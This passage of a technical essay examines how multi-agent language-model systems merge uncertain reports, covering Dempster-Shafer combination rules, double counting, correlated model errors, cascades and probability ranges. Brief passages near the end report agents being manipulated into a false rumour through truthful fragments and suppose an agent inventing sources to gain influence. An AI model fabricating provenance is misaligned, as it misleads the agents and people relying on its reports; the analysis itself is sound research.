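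Dezert and Smarandache also argue that conflicting sources can both be fully reliable. In their example, a mathematics teacher calls a student very good and an English teacher calls the same student very bad. This is a poor counterexample because the teachers are answering different questions. Arnaud Martin notes that reports about different things should not be combined.

Agents built on language models could easily recreate Zadeh's case by accident. If an output form has room for only two candidates, every other answer gets zero plausibility, which the agent may not have intended. An agent can avoid this by leaving a small mass on the set of all answers.

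### Other ways to handle conflict

Many researchers have instead changed what happens to the conflict. Florea, Dezert and colleagues compare several rules on Zadeh's numbers in *Adaptative combination rule and proportional conflict redistribution rule for information fusion*. The table gives the range from belief to plausibility for two of the three answers.

| Rule | Where the conflict goes | Tumour | Meningitis |
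|---|---|---|---|
| Dempster | Discarded, with the rest scaled up | 1 | 0 |
| Yager | To the set of all answers | 0.01 to 1 | 0 to 0.99 |
| Dubois and Prade | To the two answers that clashed | 0.01 to 0.19 | 0 to 0.90 |
| Smets | To the empty set | 0.01 | 0 |
| Proportional redistribution | Back to the clashing answers, in proportion to their masses | 0.028 | 0.486 |

Each rule makes a different assumption about why the sources disagree. Yager's rule treats conflict as a sign that the sources know less than they claimed. Dubois and Prade assume that when two sources disagree, at least one is right. Their rule therefore assigns 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 to "meningitis or concussion". This seems the most sensible summary of what the doctors said, and it limits the plausibility of a tumour to 0.19.

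Smets allowed for the possibility that the true answer isn't on the list, so his rule leaves a mass of 0.99 on the empty set, where a later agent can see it. If a diagnosis agent's list of defects may be incomplete, a large mass on the empty set is a reason to look for a defect that isn't on the list.

Proportional redistribution, which Dezert and Smarandache favour, splits each conflicting product between the two answers that caused it. For example, the 0.09 from "meningitis" and "tumour" divides nine to one, giving 0.081 to meningitis and 0.009 to the tumour. But the final report contains exact probabilities and no sign that the doctors contradicted each other. A simple average gives almost the same result, with 0.45 for meningitis, 0.45 for concussion and 0.1 for the tumour. B could not distinguish either result from a report by two doctors who both thought meningitis and concussion were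 about equally likely.

The rules also differ when the conflict is total. *Infinite classes of counter-examples to the Dempster's rule of combination* shows that Dempster's rule then divides by zero. In a related example from *DSmT*, three sources each rule out a different one of three possible answers. After the first two reports, Dempster's rule puts all the mass on the only answer that both allow. The third report rules that answer out, so the rule gives no result. Smets's rule puts all the mass on the empty set, where it stays whatever a fourth source reports. Proportional redistribution still gives the leading answer a mass of 0.55.

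Dezert and Smarandache count this as an advantage of proportional redistribution. However, the three reports can't all be right, and a developer who sees only the 0.55 wouldn't know that, whereas the failure of Dempster's rule would show it. When reports conflict totally, the developer should find out which source is wrong.

In less extreme cases, Dempster's rule can do well. Florea and colleagues simulated 25 sensor reports about an unknown object that could be any of 135 types. Each report had a 30 percent chance of being false. All four rules they tried identified the right type. Dempster's rule gave it almost all the probability, while the others left a substantial share for a type that differed in only one feature. The researchers preferred the less certain results, but a single simulated sequence can't show which rule is better calibrated.

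### When the order matters

Dempster's and Smets's rules give the same result whatever order the reports are combined in. The other rules can give very different results depending on the order. Suppose one agent puts 0.9 on answer a, two agents each put 0.9 on answer b, and all three leave 0.1 uncommitted.

If a chain using Yager's rule first merges the report for a with one report for b, the conflict is 0.81. The rule adds this to the uncommitted mass, which becomes 0.82. Merging the second report for b then moves 90% of that mass to b, and the final belief in b is 0.828. If the chain merges the two reports for b first, the belief in b is 0.99. Merging the report for a then turns 90% of that belief into conflict, and the final belief in b is 0.099.

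| Rule | Belief in b if a reports first | Belief in b if a reports last |
|---|---|---|
| Dempster | 0.908 | 0.908 |
| Yager | 0.828 | 0.099 |
| Dubois and Prade | 0.828 | 0.099 |
| Proportional redistribution | 0.791 | 0.566 |
| Smets | 0.099, with 0.891 on the empty set | The same |

For comparison, if each report is evidence with a likelihood ratio of 10, Bayes' rule gives b a probability of 10/11, or 0.909.

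Yager's remedy is to store the unscaled products, merge every new report with those, and move the conflict only at the end. The result then no longer depends on the order of the reports, but it is almost vacuous even though two agents agree against one, with a belief in b of 0.099 and a plausibility of 0.991.

In a chain, this remedy requires each agent to keep the conflict separate, as Smets's rule does, and to send it in its own field alongside the unredistributed masses. The last agent can then choose how to treat the conflict. If an intermediate agent has already turned the conflict into ignorance, the next agent can't tell it from a genuine lack of evidence.

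### Evidence or bounds?

Many disputes about Dempster's rule arise because the same masses can express either bounds on a probability or the strength of a piece of evidence, and the two meanings need different rules. Joseph Halpern and Ronald Fagin described this problem in their 1992 paper *Two Views of Belief*. Pearl made a similar point, interpreting belief as the probability that the evidence proves a claim rather than as a lower limit on the probability that the claim is true.

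Suppose two auditors study one production line, and each reports that between 60 and 80 percent of its parts are faulty. These reports are bounds on a frequency, and together they still allow anything from 60 to 80 percent. Written as masses, each report is identical to A's, and Dempster's rule would merge them into a range of 0.79 to 0.84. If the true figure is 65 percent, that range excludes it, even though both auditors were right.

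Now suppose two sensors examine the same part, and each sends a log entry like the one behind A's report, whose meaning depends on the sensor's software version. If the software versions are independent, the second entry is new evidence, and Dempster's rule correctly raises the belief in a fault to 0.79. Keeping the range at 0.6 to 0.8 would ignore that evidence.

*On the Combinability of Evidence in the Dempster-Shafer Theory* (Zadeh and Ralescu, 1986) treats masses as shares of a population. Two reports can be combined only if there could be a population in which the two sources' entries overlap for every individual. In other words, some single probability distribution must fit both reports. Zadeh's doctors fail this test because the first puts meningitis at 0.9 and the second puts it at zero. But two inspectors who give a fault probabilities of 0.7 and 0.8 also fail, although their reports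 can be combined if each comes from separate evidence. The test is therefore suitable when reports are read as bounds on a probability, but too strict when they are read as evidence.

Smets's method for passing on a report gave a slightly wider range than the credal calculation, so confusing bounds with evidence did little harm there. When B merges reports, the same confusion can produce a narrow range in the wrong place. B can't tell from the numbers which meaning A intended, so A has to state in its message whether they are bounds or evidence.

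### Current uses

Dempster's rule remains popular with developers. *Evidential Multimodal Transformers with Dempster-Shafer Fusion for Emotion Recognition* (2026) describes a single model that merges several kinds of input. The paper chooses Dempster's rule over Yager's on the grounds that the rescaling step rejects inconsistent inputs, such as those from a failed sensor. But in Zadeh's case, the same step turned a conflict of 0.99 into certainty. *EviRank* (2026), which estimates how confident a language model should be in a ranking, assigns each source a reliability before merging. It calculates this reliability from the source's own stated uncertainty, so a source that is confidently wrong keeps most of its weight.

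*Group Perspective Matters* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses Dempster's rule in debates between language models. Its system, DEAR, measures how similar the models' conclusions and reasoning are and converts the similarities into each model's tendency to consult each of the others. It then uses the masses merged by Dempster's rule to adjust how random the models' next answers will be. The rule never merges the answers themselves. With Qwen3-8B, DEAR averaged 72.3 percent accuracy on four sets of mathematics problems, compared with 66.6 percent for the best alternative. Replacing Dempster's rule with a simple average lowered accuracy.

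Their paper's definition of the rule requires independent inputs, but the design violates this. The similarity between two models is the same in both directions, so one number contributes to both models' masses, and the rule may then merge them as if they were separate evidence. This probably does limited damage, because with three models the formula always leaves at least 60 percent of each report uncommitted, so an extreme conflict like Zadeh's can't occur. The experiments show that the whole system works well on these tasks, but they don't show that its merged masses are accurate.

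*Multi-Agent Framework for Audit Risk Assessment* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) did measure the calibration of its system, UMAR, which predicts whether a company will have to correct its accounts. UMAR's three agents are trained classifiers that use management's written discussion, financial ratios and the auditor's main concerns. On 640 company reports from 2023, the average gap between predicted and actual rates was 0.052 with Dempster's rule and 0.081 with simple averaging. AUROC was 0.782 with the rule and 0.758 with averaging. About 8 percent of the companies in the full data set had to correct their accounts, so the test probably included around 50 such cases, too few to be sure of a difference this small.

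Another problem with UMAR is that it calculates the uncommitted mass from the entropy of each agent's probability, so a probability of 0.5 always becomes a vacuous report, whether it comes from extensive data or none. A probability of 0.7 becomes a mass of 0.08 on "high risk", 0.04 on "low risk" and 0.88 on "either". When all three agents give 0.7, the final score is only 0.56. This could easily go unnoticed in the overall calibration figure, because the agents all agreed on low risk for 87 percent of the companies. Wang and colleagues describe the scores as independent but don't report testing whether the agents' errors are related.

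*GSAR* (Kamelhar, 2026) checks reports by teams of language-model agents that investigate computer failures. Kamelhar decided against Dempster's rule, arguing that the outputs of different tools within one investigation aren't independent and that the full calculation would be too slow. GSAR instead scores the share of claims that the evidence supports, giving more weight to claims checked with a tool than to a model's own inferences. Contradicted claims stay in the total and lower the score. When Kamelhar removed this penalty in a test with 1,000 cases, the average score rose by 0.058, although the evidence was the same. Dempster's rule removes conflict from its total in a similar way when it divides by 1 − K.

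Denœux's cautious rule is another option for evidence that may overlap. A developer could also tell the receiving model to count each source only once, but Shao, Rezaei and Kamali found in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (2026) that this instruction made some models' estimates less accurate.

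## What if several agents rely on the same source?

Double counting means treating evidence that has already been counted as if it were new. Suppose two agents, starting from even odds, each put the probability that a pump part is faulty at 0.8. Multiplying their odds gives a probability of about 0.94, which is right if they examined separate evidence. If one only repeated the other, the probability is still 0.8. The table shows the effect of merging identical reports as if they were independent.

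| Each agent's report | One report | Two reports | Five reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of 0.8, multiplying odds | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.999 |
| Mass of 0.8 on "faulty" and 0.2 on "either", Dempster's rule | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.9997 |
| Range of 0.6 to 0.8, multiplying odds | 0.60 to 0.80 | 0.69 to 0.94 | 0.88 to 0.999 |

If the reports are copies, the first column is correct however many there are. After five copies of "0.8", the receiver puts the chance that the part is sound at about one in a thousand, when it is actually one in five. A range doesn't help, because the whole range moves upwards and after five copies no longer overlaps with the original. Ranges that bound a frequency are safer, because merging copies of them changes nothing.

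### Paths that meet again

Double counting can happen even when no agent copies a whole report. Suppose A finds evidence in the photograph with a likelihood ratio of 4 in favour of a fault and sends its conclusion to both B and C. B adds evidence from a maintenance log, with a ratio of 2, and reports odds of 8 to 1. C adds evidence from a supplier's records, with a ratio of 3, and reports 12 to 1. If D multiplies these odds, it gets 96 to 1, a probability of 0.99. The correct odds are 4 × 2 × 3 = 24 to 1, a probability of 0.96. D could correct this by dividing by 4, but only if it could identify the photograph as evidence in both reports and had the photograph's likelihood ratio.

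Loops are worse because the same opinion can come back on every pass, as Škorić and colleagues show for networks of trust. Suppose B and C have both heard A's 0.8 and know nothing else. If they exchange odds and multiply, each agent's odds rise from 4 to 16. If they do it again, the odds rise to 256, a probability of 0.996, although neither agent has learned anything new about the photograph.

### One cause behind several reports

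Agents can also share a source even when they use different data. Suppose several agents read different sensors that all respond to a pump's vibration. The pump vibrates in 80 percent of cases when the part is faulty and in 20 percent when the part is sound, and each sensor correctly reports whether the pump is vibrating 90 percent of the time. If every sensor detects vibration, the probability of a fault is as follows:

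| Sensors that agree | Correct probability | Multiplying odds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| 2 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.995 |

More sensors make it more certain that the pump is vibrating, but they can't show whether a fault is the cause, so the probability of a fault never exceeds 0.8. The calculation uses a formula from *ANCHOR* (2026), a method for estimating probabilities with language models. The formula describes how a shared hidden cause makes clues occur together more often than they would if they were independent.

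*Multi-Agent Screening* (2026) proves a general version for agents whose outputs depend on the truth only through a shared representation. Unless that representation determines the truth, some error remains no matter how many agents are added. No statistic calculated from the outputs can distinguish a correct consensus from a mistaken one. To determine whether the pump only happens to vibrate, a receiver needs a different kind of evidence, such as an X-ray of the part.

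### Do language models make the same mistakes?

Developers sometimes use models from different companies, hoping their errors will be independent. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. On one, with 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average, compared with a third of the time for random choices. On the other, with 349 models, they chose the same wrong answer 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent for random choices. Models from the same company shared more errors. More accurate models did too, even when they came from different companies, so replacing every agent with a better model could make their remaining errors less independent.

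Shared mistakes also weaken checks by another model. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade the others, the grading model overestimated the accuracy of weaker models because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake. Something similar can happen at a hand-off, since models adopt a source's error more often when it matches an answer they already find plausible, according to *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026).

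Voting helps little when models make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4 percent of questions, so the vote sometimes rejected a right answer. Some of the vote's shortfall may come from counting weaker models equally.

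A standard formula shows how much correlated reports are worth. If the errors of k reports follow a normal distribution with equal variances, and every pair has correlation ρ, the reports are worth

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent ones. This can never exceed 1/ρ, so with a correlation of 0.5, a thousand reports are worth less than two. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77. At that level, three models are worth about 1.2 independent ones. It gives 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters, which would make three people worth 1.9 to 2.5. The comparison may be unfair to the models. If a forecast's error is its distance from what happened, a surprising event makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction, and the amount of surprise depends on the questions.

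### What happens when agents talk

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Graph for Multi-Agent LLM Calibration*, measured how much of the correlation comes from communication. They made 20 agents by pairing each of four open-weight models with five prompt styles. The agents answered questions from five benchmarks, first alone and then in four arrangements for sharing answers. In the chain, each agent saw all the earlier answers. In the debate, every agent saw all the others' answers once and could revise its own. In the tree, answers passed upwards from pairs of agents. In the hub, one agent saw everyone's answers while the rest worked alone.

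Even when agents worked alone, with different models and prompts, the correlation between one agent being right and another being right was about 0.35. Some of this must come from questions that are hard for every model. The table shows how much each arrangement added to this correlation, along with the calibration error of the vote share (the fraction of agents that gave the winning answer).

| Arrangement | Added correlation | Calibration error (%) |
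|---|---|---|
| No communication | 0 | 18.0 |
| Hub | 0.01 | 17.6 |
| Tree | 0.07 | 14.8 |
| Debate | 0.12 | 14.6 |
| Chain | 0.18 | 19.5 |

The correlation between two agents was about 0.10 higher when they shared an underlying model, but only 0.01 higher when they shared a prompt style. The 0.10 figure should be read cautiously, because the same analysis found that the model explained almost none of the overall variation. Still, it suggests that giving one model several roles does little to make its errors independent.

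Communication made errors more correlated in every arrangement, but the debate and the tree still improved calibration. When agents didn't communicate, the wrong ones often gave many different answers, so a correct answer could win with a small share of the vote and look less reliable than it was. Communication brought more agents to the right answer. In the chain, 55 percent of agents that had been wrong on school mathematics problems when working alone became right, and only 6 percent of those that had been right became wrong.

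On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, the chain led 32 percent of the agents that were initially right to switch to wrong answers, and corrected 9 percent of those that were initially wrong. Average accuracy still rose by 0.6 percentage points because most agents had started out wrong. A developer who looked only at accuracy would therefore miss the loss of correct answers. The vote share was also overconfident on these questions, since agents had converged on the same wrong answers.

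Huang and colleagues propose CAGE-CAL, a trained model that estimates whether the winning answer is right. It compares a graph of the agents working alone with a graph of them after they communicate. Its calibration error was 5.6 percent, compared with 7.0 percent for the best alternative, and its AUROC was 0.836, compared with 0.735. It did nearly as well on arrangements left out of its training. Most of the improvement came from the second graph, and adding the comparison with the first raised AUROC by only 0.006. The method needs past questions with known answers, and the agents must answer each question twice.

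Agents can repeat one another's mistakes even if each reasons correctly. Suppose each agent in a chain has a private clue that is right 70 percent of the time. Each sees the earlier agents' verdicts but not their clues, and follows its own clue if the evidence is balanced. If the first two agents say "faulty", their clues give odds of (7/3)² in favour of a fault. If the third agent's clue points to "sound", the odds are still 7/3, so it also says "faulty". Every later agent is in the same position, so it says "faulty" whatever its own clue.

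Economists call this an information cascade. The chance that the agents settle on the wrong verdict is 0.09/(0.09 + 0.49), or about 16 percent, however long the chain is. If 101 agents voted using only their own clues, the majority would be wrong less than once in 10,000 cases. After a cascade, 101 matching verdicts may contain only as much evidence as the first two, and a receiver that multiplies their odds would be almost certain of a conclusion whose actual probability is 0.84. *Interacting Large Language Model Agents. Interpretable Models and Social Learning* (2024) proves that language-model agents following a protocol of this kind must start herding after a finite number of steps. The proof covers agents that update by Bayes' rule, so it doesn't show how often agents that simply chat will herd. Agents can avoid the cascade by passing on their clues, or the likelihood ratios of those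 clues, instead of their verdicts.

### The cautious rule

When agents can't tell how much their evidence overlaps, they can combine it with an idempotent rule, so that repeating the same evidence has no effect. Arnaud Martin argues that dependent sources require such a rule. For mass functions, the usual choice is Denœux's cautious rule. *Combining partially independent belief functions* (Chebbah, Martin and Ben Yaghlane, 2015) explains how it works.

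The simplest kind of report puts a mass of 1 − w on one set of answers and w on the set of all answers, where w is the report's weight. A report of 0.8 on "faulty" and 0.2 on "either" has a weight of 0.2. More complicated mass functions break down into components of this kind, each with its own weight. For each set of answers, Dempster's rule multiplies the two reports' weights, while the cautious rule takes the smaller one. If both reports put 0.8 on "faulty", Dempster's rule gives a weight of 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 and a belief of 0.96, while the cautious rule keeps the weight at 0.2 and the belief at 0.8. The cautious rule also gives the same result whatever order the reports are combined in.

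The cautious rule's drawback is that independent evidence for the same claim adds nothing. If one inspector gives "faulty" a mass of 0.8 and another, working separately, gives it 0.7, the cautious rule returns 0.8, while Dempster's rule would correctly return 0.94. The cautious rule also works only if both reports leave some mass on the set of all answers, so it can't merge ordinary probabilities directly, as *Evidential Information Fusion on Possibilistic Structure* (Zhou, Cui and colleagues, 2026) points out.

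The cautious rule can even double count when one source supports two different claims. Suppose a part has one of four defects: a crack, a worn seal, the wrong size or a bad casting. From the same photograph, one agent puts 0.8 on "crack or worn seal" and another puts 0.8 on "crack or wrong size". Each leaves the other 0.2 uncommitted because the photograph may show the wrong part. Because the two sets differ, the cautious rule has no pair of weights to compare and combines the reports as Dempster's rule would. The belief that the defect is not a bad casting rises to 1 − 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.96, although it should stay at 0.8 because both reports rely on the same photograph.

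Chebbah and colleagues offer a rule between the cautious rule and multiplication, with the balance set by how independent the sources are. They estimate independence from many past reports on the same cases by grouping each source's reports into clusters and checking whether the clusters match. This could make accurate sources look dependent, because two good doctors who never speak will often give matching diagnoses. Kim and colleagues compare only the wrong answers, which avoids that problem but requires cases with known answers.

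### Averaging and multiplying

For probabilities, the simplest idempotent rule is the linear pool, a weighted average. The logarithmic pool instead multiplies the odds after raising each to the power of its weight:

pooled odds = (odds₁)^w₁ × (odds₂)^w₂.

If the weights sum to one, both pools combine two reports of 0.8 into 0.8. If every weight is one, the logarithmic pool multiplies the reports, as is usual for independent evidence.

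Averaging conflicts with Bayesian updating because the result depends on whether new evidence arrives before or after the merge. Suppose two agents give a fault probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8, and both then see evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4 in favour of a fault. Averaging first gives 0.5, and updating on the evidence raises that to 0.8. If each agent updates first, they reach 0.5 and 0.94, which average 0.72. The logarithmic pool with equal weights gives 0.8 in either order.

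But the logarithmic pool has its own problem with three or more answers, because it can change a probability on which the agents agree. Suppose one agent assigns probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 to a crack, a worn seal and a wrong size, and another assigns 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4. Both agents put a crack at 0.5, but the pool puts it at 0.56 because their disagreement about the other two defects lowers the probabilities of those defects. If the agents had reported only "crack" and "something else", the result would have been 0.5. The linear pool gives 0.5 in both cases. As in Zadeh's case, the logarithmic pool also assigns zero to any answer that at least one agent puts at zero.

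A developer who knows roughly how correlated the reports are can choose weights that sum to more than one, using the formula for correlated errors to estimate the total. For five reports with a correlation of 0.5, the total is 5/3. If each report gives a probability of 0.8, or odds of 4 to 1, the combined odds are 4^(5/3), or about 10 to 1, which is a probability of 0.91. This is only a rough guide for yes-or-no reports, because the formula assumes normally distributed errors.

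Engineers who track vehicles have the same problem with numerical estimates. In covariance intersection, each agent sends an estimate x and a covariance matrix P, which describes the size of its errors and the links between them. The merged report is

P⁻¹ = ωP₁⁻¹ + (1 − ω)P₂⁻¹

x = P(ωP₁⁻¹x₁ + (1 − ω)P₂⁻¹x₂),

where the receiver chooses ω between 0 and 1, usually to make P as small as possible. If neither agent understates its own errors, the merged report doesn't understate them either, whatever the correlation between the agents. For normal distributions, this is the same as a logarithmic pool whose weights sum to one.

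For a single quantity, covariance intersection gains no precision from a second report that is as precise as the first. Two estimates of a repair time, each with a standard deviation of one day, still have a standard deviation of one day after merging, compared with 0.71 if their errors were independent. The method helps more when each agent is more precise about a different quantity. Suppose one agent's estimates have standard deviations of one day for the repair time and three for the delivery time, and the other's have three and one. With ω at 0.5, the merged standard deviation is 1.34 days for both quantities, compared with 0.95 if the errors were independent. Shao and colleagues mention a variant, split covariance intersection, that recovers some of the lost precision when an agent can separate out the part of its error that is known to be independent.

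### Voting on sets of answers

When agents send sets of answers, the receiver can merge them with a guarantee that holds however the agents' errors depend on each other. Suppose K agents each send a set that misses the true answer with probability at most α, and the receiver keeps every answer that appears in more than half of the sets. *Merging uncertainty sets via majority vote* (Gasparin and Ramdas, 2024) gives a short proof that the merged set misses the true answer with probability at most 2α.

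Let M be the number of sets that miss the true answer. Its average is at most Kα, because averages add up whether or not the misses are related. The merged set leaves out the true answer only if at least half of the sets do, so M must be K/2 or more. By Markov's inequality, the probability that a non-negative quantity reaches some level is at most its average divided by that level. Therefore

P(merged set misses) = P(M ≥ K/2) ≤ Kα / (K/2) = 2α.

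The bound is slightly better for an odd number of agents. If five agents each miss in 100 of 1,000 cases, they miss 500 times in total. The vote fails only when at least three agents miss together, so it can fail in at most 166 cases. The table compares the vote with the intersection (only the answers in every set) and the union (the answers in any set) for five sets that each miss 10 percent of the time.

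| Merged set | Copies (% missed) | Independent (% missed) | Worst case (% missed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intersection | 10 | 41 | 50 |
| Majority vote | 10 | 0.9 | 16.7 |
| Union | 10 | 0.001 | 10 |

The union is the safest option but can become very large. Gasparin and Ramdas prove that the majority set is never more than twice the average size of the original sets. If the original sets are intervals, the majority set is also never wider than the widest of them. The same method works for probability ranges if each range contains the true frequency with a known probability.

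To guarantee 90 percent coverage after a vote, a developer needs sets with 95 percent coverage from each agent, which makes the sets longer. The receiver also can't report the 0.9 percent miss rate unless it knows that the agents' errors are independent. With only two agents, the vote is the intersection of their sets, which can occasionally be empty.

### Keeping a record of sources

Cautious rules and votes give up some evidence because the receiver doesn't know what the reports have in common. The receiver can avoid that loss if each report comes with its provenance, a record of the sources behind it. In the branching example, B could send "photograph: 4; log: 2" and C could send "photograph: 4; supplier's records: 3". D would then count the photograph once and reach the correct odds of 24 to 1. Repeating or reordering messages doesn't change the result, but a new source still strengthens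 the conclusion. The labels have to identify the particular photograph, because two photographs of the same part may be separate evidence.

*Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) studies systems whose conclusions stay the same when someone adds agents without adding evidence. ("Sybil" is a computer-security term for one party with many false identities.) Its condition for a worthless report z is that z contains no information about the truth θ beyond what the existing reports R already contain:

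I(θ; z | R) = 0.

Whether a system can recognise such a report depends on what else it can see. The paper stresses that provenance alone doesn't determine a report's worth, because the receiver also needs assumptions about how the sources depend on one another. The five vibration sensors, for example, would have five different labels. A useful record would therefore include the documents each agent read, the model it runs on, and any known common causes.

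Shared reasoning can cause the same problem. *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026) describes agents that inferred a false rumour from true fragments of information in a shared feed. More than half still accepted the rumour, both when the system took a majority vote and when a judge with access to the original material reviewed it. Different explanations could depend on the same unverified connection between fragments. The paper suggests recording which fragments support a conclusion and which connections an agent added, much as labels for unknowns show when two ranges depend on the same assumption.

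The record also has to be trustworthy. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* reports that a claimed source changes how much weight a model gives to a message, even if nothing in the conversation confirms the claim. An agent that invents three sources for one guess could therefore have more influence than an honest agent with one real source. Having software attach the source labels when an agent opens a file would be safer than asking the agent to write them.

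Even with a correct record, counting each source only once can waste evidence. Shao and colleagues constructed cases with two sources that each produced three yes-or-no reports. Each report had a 65 percent chance of being right, and they varied the correlation between reports from the same source. The table shows how many independent reports would provide as much evidence as three agreeing reports from one source, and the average squared error in the final probability under three simple rules.

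| Correlation within a source | Worth of three agreeing reports | Error, counting every report | Error, keeping each source's first report | Error, keeping each source's majority verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 0 | 0.045 | 0.019 |
| 0.3 | 1.70 | 0.009 | 0.024 | 0.005 |
| 0.6 | 1.27 | 0.021 | 0.012 | 0.001 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.030 | 0 | 0 |

Keeping just the first report from each source is right only when the others are exact copies. At every lower correlation, it was better to take the majority verdict among each source's reports and count it as one report. This also worked better than counting every report separately, unless the reports were fully independent.

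The researchers then gave the cases to language models and stated in the prompts which reports shared a source and how strongly they were correlated. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol came very close to the exact probabilities without further instructions. Telling them to use only each source's first report added 0.044 to their error when the reports were independent. Claude Haiku 5.5 treated three exact copies as worth about 2.9 independent reports. The same instruction reduced its error by 0.030 for copies but increased it by the same amount for independent reports. A developer should therefore test such an instruction on the model that will merge the reports. For the two strongest models, it would be better to supply the correlations and let them do the calculation, but in most chains somebody would first have to measure those correlations on past cases.

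## Can language models produce and use set-valued messages?

The rules for propagating and merging ranges work only if one agent can produce a meaningful range and the next can use it. A language model normally chooses its words from a single probability distribution, which doesn't provide a range. To get one, a developer can ask the model for it, compare several versions of the model, or train the model to output more than single probabilities.

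### Asking for a range

The easiest way to get a set-valued message from a language model is to ask for one. In *Verbalizing LLM's Higher-order Uncertainty via Imprecise Probabilities*, Yang, Muandet and colleagues (2026) asked models to give each candidate answer the smallest probability they considered plausible and the largest they considered defensible. The lower probabilities can't add up to more than one, so a program checked the sum and repeated the question if it was too high. The team measured overall imprecision as one minus that sum. For example, if agent A gives a crack a lower probability of 0.5, a worn seal 0.2, and other defects zero, the imprecision is 0.3.

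The team didn't check the upper probabilities because this measure doesn't use them, but an agent that receives the ranges needs them. If the upper probabilities add up to less than one, no probability distribution fits the message, so software at a hand-off should check the sums of both the lower and upper probabilities.

Researchers used an artificial task to test whether models can separate chance from ignorance. GPT-5-mini saw examples of a hidden rule for changing the letters of a word and had to apply the rule to a new word. Some letters in the examples became lower case at random. More examples could teach the model the rule but couldn't make the random part predictable. When the researchers increased the randomness, the model's ordinary uncertainty score (one minus its stated confidence) rose, but the imprecision of its ranges hardly changed. When they added examples, the imprecision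 fell along with the error rate, while the ordinary score stayed high. The ranges therefore distinguished chance from ignorance, as credal sets do with the tested and untested coins.

The benefit was less consistent on ordinary questions. The table shows AUROC for detecting wrong answers to questions with one correct answer. The last column uses the lowest and highest single probabilities from five runs of the same model.

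| Model and question set | Single probability | Stated range | Range from five runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, MMLU-Pro | 0.859 | 0.862 | 0.880 |
| GPT-5, MAQA | 0.758 | 0.771 | 0.775 |
| GPT-5, AmbigQA | 0.776 | 0.771 | 0.793 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, MMLU-Pro | 0.733 | 0.786 | 0.747 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, MAQA | 0.689 | 0.730 | 0.698 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, AmbigQA | 0.669 | 0.713 | 0.598 |

Stated ranges helped Gemini but made little difference for GPT-5. Asking for a range cost about as much as asking for a single number, while running the model five times cost several times more. None of these results shows whether a stated range, such as 0.6 to 0.8, contains the true frequency.

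Yang and colleagues also tried a format for lists of answers that may be incomplete. The model rates how possible each answer is from 0 to 1, and at least one answer must get a 1, but the ratings don't have to add up to a fixed total. The model can then rate "none of the above" as quite possible without lowering its ratings of the other answers.

### Do hedging words track confidence?

A developer wouldn't need numbers if models used hedging words reliably. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* found that models rank probability words in much the same order as people do but assign higher probabilities to both positive and negative expressions. If agent A used each word consistently, agent B could correct for this by keeping a table of how confident A had been whenever it wrote a word such as "probably".

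In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) built such tables for 13 models on 11 data sets. They measured a model's confidence in a sentence by sampling more answers to the same question and calculating the share that didn't contradict the sentence. For each hedge, they then averaged the confidence over all sentences that contained it.

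The tables worked fairly well on new questions from the same data set, with average errors of 0.08 to 0.16, depending on the model. On other data sets, the errors were 0.12 to 0.29, with GPT-5's rising from 0.11 to 0.26. A table made from A's reports on pump parts could therefore mislead B when A reports on delivery times.

The order of the words looked more stable than their values largely because the researchers counted the absence of a hedge as one of the markers. With that marker included, the rank correlation between data sets was at least 0.68 for 11 of the 13 models. When they removed it, the correlation fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, though it did not fall for the small Qwen3-1.7B. With most models, B can learn something from whether A hedged at all, but much less from which hedge A chose.

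### Several versions of one model

Manchingal, Nikolenko and Cuzzolin (2026), in *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty*, get probability ranges from disagreement between five versions of a model. The versions share the same frozen weights, but each has its own adapter, a small set of extra weights trained for the task. The adapters differ in size, training settings and random sample of training data. For each answer, the lowest and highest of the five probabilities become the lower and upper probability. The credal set contains every mixture of the five distributions. Developers usually average such versions instead, which hides their disagreement, as with Zadeh's two doctors.

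The system returns a single answer only if that answer's lower probability is higher than the upper probability of every alternative, a rule called interval dominance. Otherwise, it returns every answer that no other answer beats in this way. If the adapters give a crack a probability of 0.55 to 0.80 and a worn seal 0.10 to 0.35, the system answers "crack". If one adapter instead gave the worn seal 0.6, the system would return both defects.

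One experiment tested this with Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on multiple-choice science questions from OpenBookQA and ARC-Challenge. The systems committed to a single answer on 73 to 91 percent of questions and were right on 89 to 98 percent of those. Across all questions, they returned 1.1 to 1.5 options on average, and these included the right answer 89 to 98 percent of the time. When answers were grouped by confidence, the ranges contained the observed accuracy in 24 of 30 groups. Most of the misses were in the most confident groups, where the adapters agreed slightly too much.

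Open-ended answers are harder because adapters can give the same answer in different words. In one case, the probability of starting with "special" ranged from 0.029 to 0.938 across adapters, mainly because some put more probability on a capital S. The system therefore generates complete answers, uses the adapters to group them by meaning, and adds up the probabilities in each group. It can't generate every possible answer, so it adds the leftover probability to the upper probability of every meaning. The leftover probability works like the uncommitted part of a mass function.

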